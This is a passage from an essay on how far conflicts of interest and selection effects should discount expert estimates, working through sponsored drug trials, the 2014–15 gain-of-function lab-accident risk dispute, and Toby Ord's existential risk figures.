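The figure of 1.27 compares sponsored trials with independent ones, so it isn't a likelihood ratio, which would compare drugs that are better with drugs that aren't. To turn it into one, a reader has to know why sponsored trials report more favorable results.

Let H be the claim that the sponsor's drug is better than the treatment it was tested against, and suppose H is true of half the drugs in independent trials. Suppose also that an independent trial favors the drug with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Independent trials then favor the drug 40% of the time, and sponsored trials, at 1.27 times that rate, favor it 50.8% of the time. Only the 1.27 is measured. The table shows four ways this ratio could arise.

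| Why sponsored trials look better | Favorable if H is true | Favorable if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence in H after a favorable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trial, for comparison | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 75% |
| All the extra favorable results are for drugs that are no better | 0.60 | 0.416 | 1.4 | 59% |
| Both kinds of drug gain 10.8 percentage points | 0.708 | 0.308 | 2.3 | 70% |
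| Both kinds of drug gain 27% | 0.762 | 0.254 | 3 | 75% |
| Sponsors test better drugs (H is true of 77%, not 50%) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 91% |

The same excess could justify a credence of 59% or 91%. In the last row, learning that a company paid for the trial should make the reader more confident in the drug. Oostrom's comparisons show that the explanation in this row accounts for part of the excess but not all of it, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 1.27 to bias. A measured discount, meaning a reduction in the likelihood ratio based on data about past reports, requires this second kind of study as well as the first.

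The overall frequency of favorable results limits how much a single one should raise our credence that a drug is better. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 heavily cited trials with industry money and reports that the results favored the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone, against about 80% of those with mixed funding. Even if a better drug always got a favorable result, seeing one in a trial funded by industry alone would raise a credence of 50% to only 54% (0.5 ÷ 0.92).

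Unpublished trials need different treatment. Suppose a company runs three trials like the independent ones in the table and publishes only the one that favors its drug. That trial multiplies the odds on H by 3, and each unfavorable trial multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Together the three multiply the odds by 0.75, so a reader who starts at 50% and learns of all three should end at 43%. The two hidden results push the credence below its starting point. They would lower it just as much if a university had hidden them, so once a reader has found them, the company's motive for hiding them is no further reason to change the credence.

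### Counting the same flaw twice

Suppose that half of sponsored trials test the drug against too low a dose of a competitor's, that no independent trials have this flaw, and that funding makes no other difference. A sound trial still has a likelihood ratio of 3. A flawed trial has a 0.4 probability of favoring a drug that is no better, instead of 0.2, so its ratio is 1.5.

A reader who knows only that a company paid for the trial should average the two cases. The chance of a favorable result for a drug that is no better is then 0.3, so the funding lowers the likelihood ratio from 3 to 2. A favorable result therefore raises the reader's credence that the drug is better from 50% to 67%.

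If the reader checks the methods and finds the low dose, the correct ratio is 1.5 and the correct credence is 60%. If she also takes off a third because a company paid, the ratio falls to 1 and her credence stays at 50%. She has then counted one flaw twice, since the only reason to distrust the funding was that it made this flaw likelier. In this example the dose screens off the funding, so she should also drop the discount if she finds that the dose was right. The correct credence is then 75%, and keeping the discount would leave her at 67% because of a flaw she knows the trial doesn't have.

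Researchers within Cochrane have disagreed about whether real trials are like this example. Bero wanted the tools for assessing bias to take funding into account. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), the statistician Jonathan Sterne argued against adding funding to Cochrane's checklist. He attributed the problem mainly to selective reporting, unpublished studies and the choice of comparison treatment, and recommended looking for those directly. He thought a company's interest was a reason to "search particularly hard for unreported or selectively reported evidence", but not in itself a reason to dismiss the evidence already in hand.

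Sterne's main example was a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, published in 2000. Patients taking Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as patients taking an older drug, naproxen. The paper suggested that naproxen protects the heart. Eleven of its thirteen principal authors had financial ties to Merck, and the other two worked there. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. His lesson is that the danger was visible in the published numbers from the start.

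That is true of the numbers, but the explanation was harder to check. The trial had no group taking neither drug, so it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them. Readers had to rely on the authors' judgment for the explanation, so it mattered that all thirteen had a connection to Merck.

Sterne's advice works to the extent that reviewers can find the flaws, and the Cochrane result suggests that their checklists miss some. Some discount for funding can therefore be justified even when reviewers find no flaws. Lundh, Boutron and colleagues (2025) offer a compromise in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*. Reviewers mark the trials whose funders or researchers raise "notable concern", and can then test whether the overall result depends on them. The method does not set the size of any discount.

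### How doctors and the public discount

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors use information about funding. They gave 269 internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes. The researchers randomly gave each trial high, medium or low rigor by changing features such as size, blinding and dropout rate. They also randomly varied the funding statement, which named a drug company, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or was missing.

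The doctors recognized good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in the better trials. But the odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the NIH had. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors had downgraded company-funded trials by similar amounts whether the methods were good or poor. This worried the researchers, who wrote that rigor should be "a primary determinant" of a trial's credibility (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, titled his accompanying editorial "Believe the data".

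The doctors have a reasonable defense. The features that Kesselheim's team varied closely resemble the checklist items that failed to explain Cochrane's gap. A summary can show that a trial was large and blinded, but not how many other trials the company left unpublished. A doctor who discounted a rigorous company trial because of what might be unpublished was not counting anything twice.

According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors were also less likely to consider a study rigorous if a company had funded it. This is harder to defend, because the methods described in the summary were the same whoever had paid. A doctor who lowers her rating of the methods because of the funder, and then lowers her confidence again for the same reason, makes the mistake in the dosing example. The experiment cannot show whether the total discount was too large, because nobody can find out whether lampytinib works.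 Not all doctors seem to discount so heavily. A 2014 randomized trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports two later experiments on people without medical training, who had less information to judge by. The participants, 439 students in the first experiment and 199 American adults in the second, read short scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how far each attack moved the ratings against the claim, in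 standard deviations.

| Added sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a specific flaw, such as no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist made up data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist made up data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
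| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant, and neither of the last two effects was distinguishable from zero. A consulting fee therefore had about as large an effect as proof that the data were fake. Fake data should reduce a study's likelihood ratio to 1, but sponsored drug trials keep a good part of their evidential value on most rows of the earlier table, so participants probably reacted too strongly to the fee. They also gave too little weight to sloppiness, since careless research can be as unreliable as biased research. In the dispute over Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI, Seymour's complaint that Hubinger's employer has an interest is the kind that swayed participants here. Gold's complaint about Hubinger's short résumé is closer to the kind that had no detectable effect.

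Participants showed little sign of taking a conflict of interest as proof that the claim was false. One claim had an average rating of 3.03 when nobody attacked it. A conflict of interest shifted students' ratings by 0.59 on average, so if that claim was typical, its rating would move to 3.62, close to the midpoint of 3.5, where someone with no opinion would be. That would also help explain why making up the data behind a claim did no more damage than an ordinary flaw. Barnes and colleagues suggest that after one attack there may be little trust left for a second to remove.

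### What catastrophe estimates lack

None of these figures carries over to estimates of existential risk. The 1.27 figure is for companies that plainly stand to gain from a good result for their own product, whereas people disagree even about which direction Hubinger's interest would push an estimate.

No one could calculate a separate figure for estimates of existential risk in the same way. Drug researchers had thousands of trials similar enough to pool, independent trials of the same drugs for comparison, and known patient outcomes. Estimates of existential risk are far fewer, they often cover different periods and events, and people disagree about which estimators count as disinterested. A critic who wants to lower Hubinger's 10% because of where he works may be right to do so, but has no set of comparable estimates with known outcomes for working out how much to lower it.

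## Enhanced influenza research: a shared calculation with disputed inputs

When an estimate is a product of several published numbers, readers who suspect the estimator of bias can replace any number they reject and multiply again, instead of guessing how much to take off the final figure. A dispute about influenza research in 2014 and 2015 is a good example, because the two sides used much the same formula but their answers differed by a factor of about 40 million.

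Virologists had altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. They hoped to learn which natural viruses might cause the next pandemic, while critics feared that an altered virus would escape and cause one. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments. That December, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a center for health security, defended the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They put the chance of creating a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory does this work. In January 2015 Ron Fouchier, who did such research at the Erasmus medical center in Rotterdam, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with an estimate of less than one event in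 33 billion years.

Even the worst pandemic that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, with 1.4 billion deaths, would not be an existential catastrophe. The dispute still matters here because both sides showed the numbers they multiplied.

### What each figure measures

A laboratory accident causes a pandemic if a worker becomes infected, the worker infects someone else, and the outbreak then spreads around the world:

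chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year = infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection spreads to others × chance that the spread becomes a pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby merged the last two factors, because nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible flu once it was widespread. For the first factor they used reports from US laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens. Those at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels, reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the merged factor they used 5% to 60%. A simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* suggested 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave the wider range. Multiplying 0.2% by the 5% to 60% range gives 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory-year.

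Fouchier took the same US reports and the same range of 5% to 60%, then adjusted both for conditions in his own laboratory, where ten people had access. His result is the chance that one of those ten becomes infected and passes the virus on, and it does not include the chance that the resulting outbreak becomes a pandemic. Others have missed this. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the field, quotes a summary by Daniel Rozell in which Fouchier predicts a laboratory-made pandemic every 33 billion years. Since some outbreaks would die out, his estimate of the chance of a pandemic would have to be lower than that. The figure of 33 billion years is also the pessimistic end of his range, which extends to 400 billion.

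### A factor of 40 million

At the pessimistic end, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate a risk of about 1.2 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, while Fouchier estimates 3 in 100 billion. The table breaks this gap into the steps Fouchier took.

| Fouchier's step | Divides the risk by | Support for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses (there were none, so he used "fewer than one") | 4 | US infection reports |
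| Count people, not laboratories (ten staff, against a US average of 34) | 3.4 | US access records |
| Extra containment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | Published efficacy of about 65% |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Published efficacy of about 80% |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumed, with some studies cited |
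| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 | Assumed, from the number of people an adult normally meets |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Ferret experiments, but the size is assumed |

The first five steps lower the infection rate about 2,000-fold, and the last three lower the chance of spread 20,000-fold. The four steps with assumed sizes multiply to 200,000, while the four with measured inputs multiply to only about 200. So most of the gap comes from judgment calls, steps that their author cannot fully support with evidence or argument. Fouchier acknowledged this, writing that nobody had an exact number for the effectiveness of individual safety measures and introducing the first factor of 10 with "I assume".

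The measured inputs also depend on judgments about which measurements apply. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk from a virus using four infections, none of them viral. Both sides divided by laboratory-years at all safety levels because the reports did not separate the levels, and both acknowledged that this understates the rate for level 3. Laboratories also report their own accidents, so their interests could affect the data before anyone uses them to make an estimate.

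### The replies

Fouchier mainly objected that an average over past laboratories ignores the precautions taken in the laboratories that do this work. He added that a decade of such flu studies had produced no recorded infection, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. He also rejected the 60% death rate in his opponents' worst case, because it came from confirmed bird flu patients and left out mild cases that no doctor saw.

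Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, examined each of Fouchier's inputs. The absence of viral infections is weaker evidence than Fouchier supposed, because by a standard statistical rule, zero events in N laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/N. Here that is about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had started with. They also objected to counting everyone with access, since some of those people rarely enter the laboratory. Records of hours worked at one US institute gave about one infection per 100 full-time years.

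They called the factor of 10 "arbitrary", though they agreed that extra precautions deserved some credit and left the amount to impartial assessors. They replaced the factor of 100 for the reduction in virus given off with 5 to 8, using a fivefold reduction from antiviral drugs and at most a 1.7-fold reduction from vaccination. They found no data behind the factor of 100 for quarantine.

They also accused Fouchier of double counting. Many workers in the US records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% was largely a rate for protected people. Reducing that rate further for the same protection counts the protection twice. The simulation had also already assumed that laboratories would isolate people they knew to be infected. This is the same mistake as in the drug-trial example, except that here it lowers the estimate of danger.

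### A career and a campaign

Fouchier declares in his letter that he was active in the research, that the European Union and NIH funded it, and that he was an inventor on a related patent. If the pause became permanent, he would lose a line of work.

His opponents had also taken public positions. Lipsitch and Inglesby had submitted their article to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the federal panel reviewing the pause. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good* reported that Lipsitch argued in Scientific American, in the month of the exchange, that the research should end altogether, so a low estimate would have embarrassed him. Funding does not neatly separate the two sides, since Lipsitch also had an NIH grant.

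Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people "without a clear personal stake in the outcome" to direct the official assessment. They also questioned Fouchier's motives. He had earlier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and they wrote that his new doubts about its spread in humans seemed designed to reduce the perceived risk. Those doubts account for the factor of 2 in his calculation, so even if the accusation is right, removing them only reduces his estimate from 33 billion years to about 16 billion. The accusation weakens the estimate far less than the remark that nobody had measured the effect of quarantine.

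Not all of their choices made the risk look higher. They published a rate per worker based on hours worked but did not scale it up to a whole laboratory. For a laboratory with ten full-time staff, it would have given a pandemic risk of 0.5% to 6% a year, about 50 times their better-known range. They listed five reasons why their numbers might be too high and three why they might be too low. They also made a mistake that weakened their case, giving a minimum of 2 million deaths when their own inputs (24% of seven billion people infected and 1% of those dying) give about 17 million.

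### Replacing the suspect inputs

A reader who distrusts Fouchier can keep his measured inputs but assume that extra containment, quarantine and weaker spread do not reduce the risk. She can also assume, as his opponents do, that treatment cuts the virus staff give off by a factor of 8 rather than 100. His estimate then falls from 33 billion years to about 1.3 million years.

A reader who distrusts Lipsitch and Inglesby can likewise replace their inputs, using Fouchier's figure of one infection in 2,044 laboratory-years instead of four, and the simulation's 10% to 20% instead of the wider range. This lowers their maximum estimate from 0.12% to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 laboratory-years.

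| Pessimistic end of each estimate | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 in 800 laboratory-years | 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million-fold |
| After replacing suspect inputs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | about 130-fold |

Neither reader had to decide how biased anyone was. Most of the remaining gap comes from the effects of vaccines and drugs, which Lipsitch and Inglesby think the US records already include, and from the choice between counting people and counting laboratories. More data could help with both.

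The method treats each assumed number as testimony. Fouchier's career therefore affects how much to trust his factor of 10, just as Aisha's altitude affects how much a controller who hears only her conclusion should trust it. His career has no bearing on how many infections American laboratories reported. A reader who discards his factor should use her own guess instead, such as 3. Replacing it with 1 is too harsh unless she wants an upper limit, because few people think that training and sealed equipment achieve nothing.

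Gryphon Scientific's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, a set of slides from the government's later assessment, describes a similar procedure without the distrust. Analysts vary one input at a time, such as how easily the virus spreads or how closely a laboratory monitors its staff, and see which ones change the total most. A reader short of time should check those inputs first, since investigating someone's motives for a number is of little use if the number hardly affects the answer.

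### The formula is a choice too

A critic can object that this exempts the formula from scrutiny. Someone chose to multiply these factors and leave out others, and their interests can influence that choice as easily as the numbers.

The objection is strong in this case. Fouchier multiplies the effects of the safeguards as if they were independent, but treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose that together they cut the risk 500-fold, but only when staff notice the exposure. If staff notice 90% of exposures, the overall reduction is only about tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections, which suggests that unnoticed exposures are common. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists three SARS outbreaks that came from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan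 and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

Fouchier's formula also covers only infections inside his laboratory. In three incidents that came to light in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they wrongly thought it was harmless or did not know what it contained. The sending laboratory's precautions do not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. If such accidents had even a one in 10 million chance per year of starting an outbreak, they would add a risk more than 3,000 times Fouchier's entire estimate, far more than any plausible change to his factor of 2 would add.

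But Lipsitch and Inglesby could make both objections because he had written the formula down. A reader can add a term for accidents elsewhere, or treat noticed and unnoticed exposures separately, and keep the other numbers. Readers can therefore change many parts of the formula, just as they can change the inputs. They can't add a term that nobody has thought of, and for that problem Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to the warning by Ord and colleagues that the argument itself may be flawed.

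As with the collider papers, an estimator's interests are most useful as a guide to what the estimate may leave out. A laboratory head knows his own precautions well but has little reason to look for accidents in other laboratories, while a campaigner has the opposite incentive. Fouchier quantified precautions that his opponents had only mentioned, and they found accidents he had left out. A formula that has survived criticism from both sides deserves more trust than one that only allies have read, though both sides can still miss the same thing. Neither calculation covers deliberate misuse, which Lipsitch and Inglesby said still needed assessment.

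### Gryphon's assessment and the 2026 policy

The government hired an outside company to make the assessment independent. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) records a public symposium in December 2014 on how to design the assessment. ("Gain-of-function" research usually means research that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.) In March 2015, NIH gave a $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis company in Maryland, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

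The separation was incomplete, since NIH had funded some of the research in question, including Fouchier's, and also paid for the assessment. The advisory board approved a framework for the study, and its working group saw preliminary results, as NIH's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* shows. Inglesby and Fouchier did not help direct the study, but both sat on the panel that discussed its findings. *High Risk Research* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, nonetheless calls the study independent.

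Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the board that the study was comparative. It measured how much riskier work with enhanced viruses is than work with natural ones, which avoids some of the dispute about absolute rates. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless uses an absolute estimate from Gryphon's report of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident with such research in the United States causes a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of the work is American, to get a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. If the American share were a half, the worldwide risk would be half as large.

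Gryphon's figure covers a whole country, so comparing it with the earlier ones requires a count of laboratories. One count found 14 worldwide doing this kind of work on bird flu in 2017. If a quarter were American, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate implies roughly 0.04% to 0.4% a year for the United States, which overlaps with Gryphon's range. Even Gryphon's lowest figure is about 200,000 times what Fouchier's highest would imply. NIH funds the research, so its interest should have lowered Gryphon's number if it had any effect. The result is therefore better evidence against Fouchier than another estimate from a campaigner would have been, although Gryphon had to make assumptions of its own.

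US policy has since moved from assessing this research toward refusing to fund it. Guidance from 2017 required an independent expert review, but *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the review could be internal. In May 2025 the White House ordered a new policy, and NIH suspended funding for projects the following month. The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on July 20. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of making a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could result. Borderline projects go to a single national review body whose members must have no conflicts of interest.

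However, the scientist applying for the grant makes the first decision. She must state in writing whether her project could fall under the ban, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. The test is whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". The policy calls for a risk-benefit assessment of borderline projects but doesn't give a formula. A reviewer who gets only the scientist's overall judgment can't replace individual inputs, so the review has to rely more on conflict-of-interest rules.

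The deadlines for setting up the review body and issuing guidance fell in October and November 2026, and institutions have until January 2027 to comply. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the new system is running. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that they cover 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. It also reports that Lipsitch, now at Stanford, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. His worry that it could be too strict deserves some extra weight because he campaigned for tighter rules.

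Better data would narrow the dispute further. GAO found that the US health department does not always publish key information about its risk reviews. In 2015, Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to break down accidents by safety level. A draft NIH policy (2026) would require NIH-supported institutions to report every incident at the two highest safety levels, including incidents involving natural pathogens, which current rules on genetically modified material do not cover. That would improve the count of infections, but calculating an infection rate also requires the number of laboratory-years at each level.

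## Toby Ord's one in six: an estimate that rests on judgment

A better count of laboratory accidents would barely affect the best-known estimate of the existential risk from engineered diseases. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, put that risk at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he doubts that much of it comes from research like Fouchier's. He worries more about armies and cults that might design a disease to kill as many people as possible, and there are too few past cases of that kind to calculate a rate.

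The book's headline figure is 1 in 6, Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause within the century. In a May 2026 lecture on the website of the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister cited it as the chance of human extinction, but Ord's estimate also includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Main support |
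|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Sky surveys and impact records |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | Humanity's survival so far |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | Some data and models, much judgment |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgment |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | Judgment |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | Judgment |
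| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | Judgment |
| Total | 1 in 6 | |

If these causes are independent, their combined risk is about 18%, close to Ord's total. AI accounts for more than half of that risk, and all the natural risks together account for less than a thousandth.

Ord warned readers not to take the numbers as "completely objective", and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, admired the book but found this surprisingly precise. Aird thought someone might study the question for a decade and still not know how many zeros the number should have. A commenter suggested that the factor of 3 is just rounding, because a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by √10, or about 3.2, in either direction. Even then, Ord would be claiming to know the right power of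 ten for the probability of something that has never happened.

Ord's method relies heavily on judgment. He starts with an impression of how large a risk is and adjusts it as evidence comes in, instead of treating the risk as negligible until scientists show otherwise. In reaching his total, he also assumes that humanity will start to take these dangers seriously. If it doesn't, he thinks the risk is about twice as high.

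In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new figures, explaining that "none of them have moved that far".

The size of Ord's estimates matters for the book's argument. As *Critical review of The Precipice* points out, his thesis is that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk that it can't sustain. The chance of getting through ten centuries is 16% if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, but 90% if it is 1 in 100, in which case the period could go on for a very long time.

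### Asteroids and engineered pandemics

Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids large enough to threaten civilization, so most of the remaining danger comes from the few they have missed. In the book, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid one to ten kilometers across hits Earth this century at about 1 in 120,000, and the chance for anything larger at below 1 in 150 million. The existential risk from asteroids lies between these figures, and is closer to the first the more of these impacts would cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate, which also covers comets, is 1 in a million. The surveys determine the range, and Ord relied on his judgment about who would survive to choose a figure within it.

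The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that even here no data can show how likely humanity is to deflect an asteroid. But deflection could only lower the risk, so 1 in 120,000 is still an upper bound.

The figure for all natural risks comes partly from a calculation that anyone can repeat. Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had a 1% chance of destroying us each century, our chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this record points to a risk below 1 in 2,000 per century. But at exactly 1 in 2,000, we would have had a 37% chance of surviving, the same weak result that Kent found in the physicists' Moon calculation. By the rule Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, 2,000 centuries without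 a catastrophe exclude only risks above about 1 in 670 per century. The figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore also depends on other evidence or judgment.

No such ceiling exists for engineered pandemics. Ord starts from natural pandemics, whose risk he puts at about 1 in 10,000. Natural germs evolve to spread and kill their hosts only as far as that helps them, whereas someone designing a weapon would be trying to kill. This is a good reason to put the engineered risk higher, but it doesn't show how much higher. Ord's two figures differ by a factor of more than 300, and a reader who accepted every step of his reasoning could settle on a factor of 3 or 30 without making a mistake. titotal says that "made up" numbers are unavoidable on a question like this.

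Washington Legal Foundation's *Can big government fend off human extinction* (2020) proposes asking whether an expert has the facts needed to support a claim, and concludes that anyone who announces a one-in-six chance of the world ending "has not a clue". The test is sensible, but its result depends on which risk in Ord's total it is applied to. Ord has most of the facts he needs to estimate the risk from asteroids, but few of those he needs for engineered pandemics.

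A reader who thinks Ord is far too gloomy could lower his pandemic figure a thousandfold without contradicting any record, but she could hardly change his asteroid figure in any way that matters, because even its upper bound is tiny. Ord's career, friends and convictions were the same when he wrote both figures, so this difference comes entirely from how much of each figure is judgment.

### What a critic may assume

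Readers who trust Ord already rely on facts about him. Aird writes that just learning Ord's views moved him a good way toward them, because Ord is clearly very intelligent and has thought about the subject for much longer than he has. That is a reasonable response to testimony, but someone who raises their credence because of Ord's years of study can't call it a fallacy when a critic lowers their own credence because of how Ord came to the subject.

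The critic does have to follow the independence requirement, which Christensen tries to state exactly in *Formulating Independence*. His main example, Alicia, is much like the volunteer who drank the drugged coffee. She is 99% confident of her answer to a puzzle about birthdays when she learns that someone slipped her a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 30% of the time. Christensen thinks she should lower her confidence to about 70%. Like Aisha, she may not cite her own answer as proof that her reasoning was sound.

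Instead, Alicia should treat herself as a measuring device, setting aside how well her evidence supports her answer and asking how likely the answer is to be true given that someone in her condition became confident of it. She may still use facts about her reasoning, such as whether it involved birthdays. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends split a restaurant bill and get different answers. If one knows that the other is bad at sums with sevens, and the bill has three sevens, he may count that against his friend's answer, but he may not argue that his friend must have made a mistake because his own answer is right.

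Christensen gives a version with two equally good weather forecasters who disagree. One isn't entitled to dismiss her colleague's forecast on the grounds that the data make rain highly probable and he must therefore have misread them. A skeptic who puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 10,000 makes the same mistake if he dismisses Ord as an alarmist because Ord's number seems absurdly high to him. An admirer of Ord makes it too if he takes a low estimate as proof that its author is in denial.

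"People who enter this field tend to have been worried already" is a different kind of claim, because we can check it by asking people when and why they joined, without first deciding how large the risk is. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman fits the description. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recounts that Tsimerman announced a move to AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, partly out of fear that AI could kill everyone. Gowers himself doesn't fit it, as he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried to be, and until recently he had worried more about climate change.

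Ord only partly fits this pattern, because fear of the end of the world did not lead him into philosophy. He first worked on global poverty and founded a society whose members give part of their income to effective charities. But people who find the arguments about extinction convincing are also more likely to switch to that subject than people who don't.

### Motive and selection

That process differs from a motive because it requires no dishonesty. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that people often make predictions to get attention or build a reputation. Such a motive can change the number an author states or comes to believe, whereas a selection effect changes only which authors we hear from.

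Suppose a lawyer is suing a builder over a collapsed bridge. She interviews ten engineers, nine of whom blame a flood, and calls only the tenth to testify. He may be honest and excellent at his job, but the jury still gets a false idea of what engineers think, and questioning him about his fee won't correct it.

The same can happen with books. Suppose 1,000 equally able people consider the risk of catastrophe, and 100 of them reach a high estimate. Half of those 100 publish because they think the subject is urgent, but only 2.5% of the other 900 do. The published estimates are then 50 high ones and about 22 low ones, so 69% are high, although only 10% of the 1,000 people reached a high estimate. If "high" means 1 in 6 and "low" means 1 in 1,000, the average published estimate is 11.5%, while the average over all 1,000 people is 1.8%.

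H is again the claim that an ideal assessor would reach a high estimate. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people would reach a high estimate if H is true, and 100 would if H is false. The publication rates stay the same, and the reader starts with a credence of 10% in H.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| A person chosen at random has a high estimate | 3 | 25% |
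| A published estimate chosen at random is high | 1.3 | 13% |
| Someone has published a high estimate | about 1 | about 10% |
| A person chosen at random has a low estimate | 0.78 | 8% |
| A published estimate chosen at random is low | 0.34 | 3.6% |

The mere existence of a book like Ord's is therefore weak evidence, because somebody would have written one either way. A low estimate from the published group lowers our credence more than a low estimate from a random person, just as testimony carries more weight when it goes against the witness's own interest. Someone who knew the publication rates could correct the distortion by counting each low estimate 20 times, without asking whether any author was biased, but nobody knows the real rates.

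In an online discussion of risk estimates, Aird guessed that selection, meaning who makes an estimate at all, causes more bias than estimators adjusting their numbers to please their audience. He thought such adjustments could push either way, because academics may go low to seem sensible, while people who mostly talk to others in the field may go high. Selection favors higher estimates because people who think the risk is tiny rarely work out a number. Readers would not seek them out anyway, because they have spent no time on the subject, so whom readers hear from depends partly on what those people would say.

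Another participant could not think of anyone who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures and who put the risk from AI below 10%. Aird named several likely candidates. He added that he had never shown he could reason seriously about tax policy, because he thought other things mattered more, and that people who doubt existential risk may be silent about it for the same reason. Still, he did not think anyone needed to change their estimates massively.

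Surveys of the field have the same problem. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has little reason to attend such a summit.

### Selected arguments and selected threats

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued in 2023 that selection also affects which arguments people hear. People who worry about AI have spent years looking for reasons to worry, and no community has put as much effort into looking for reasons not to. A newcomer can therefore weigh every argument they hear correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

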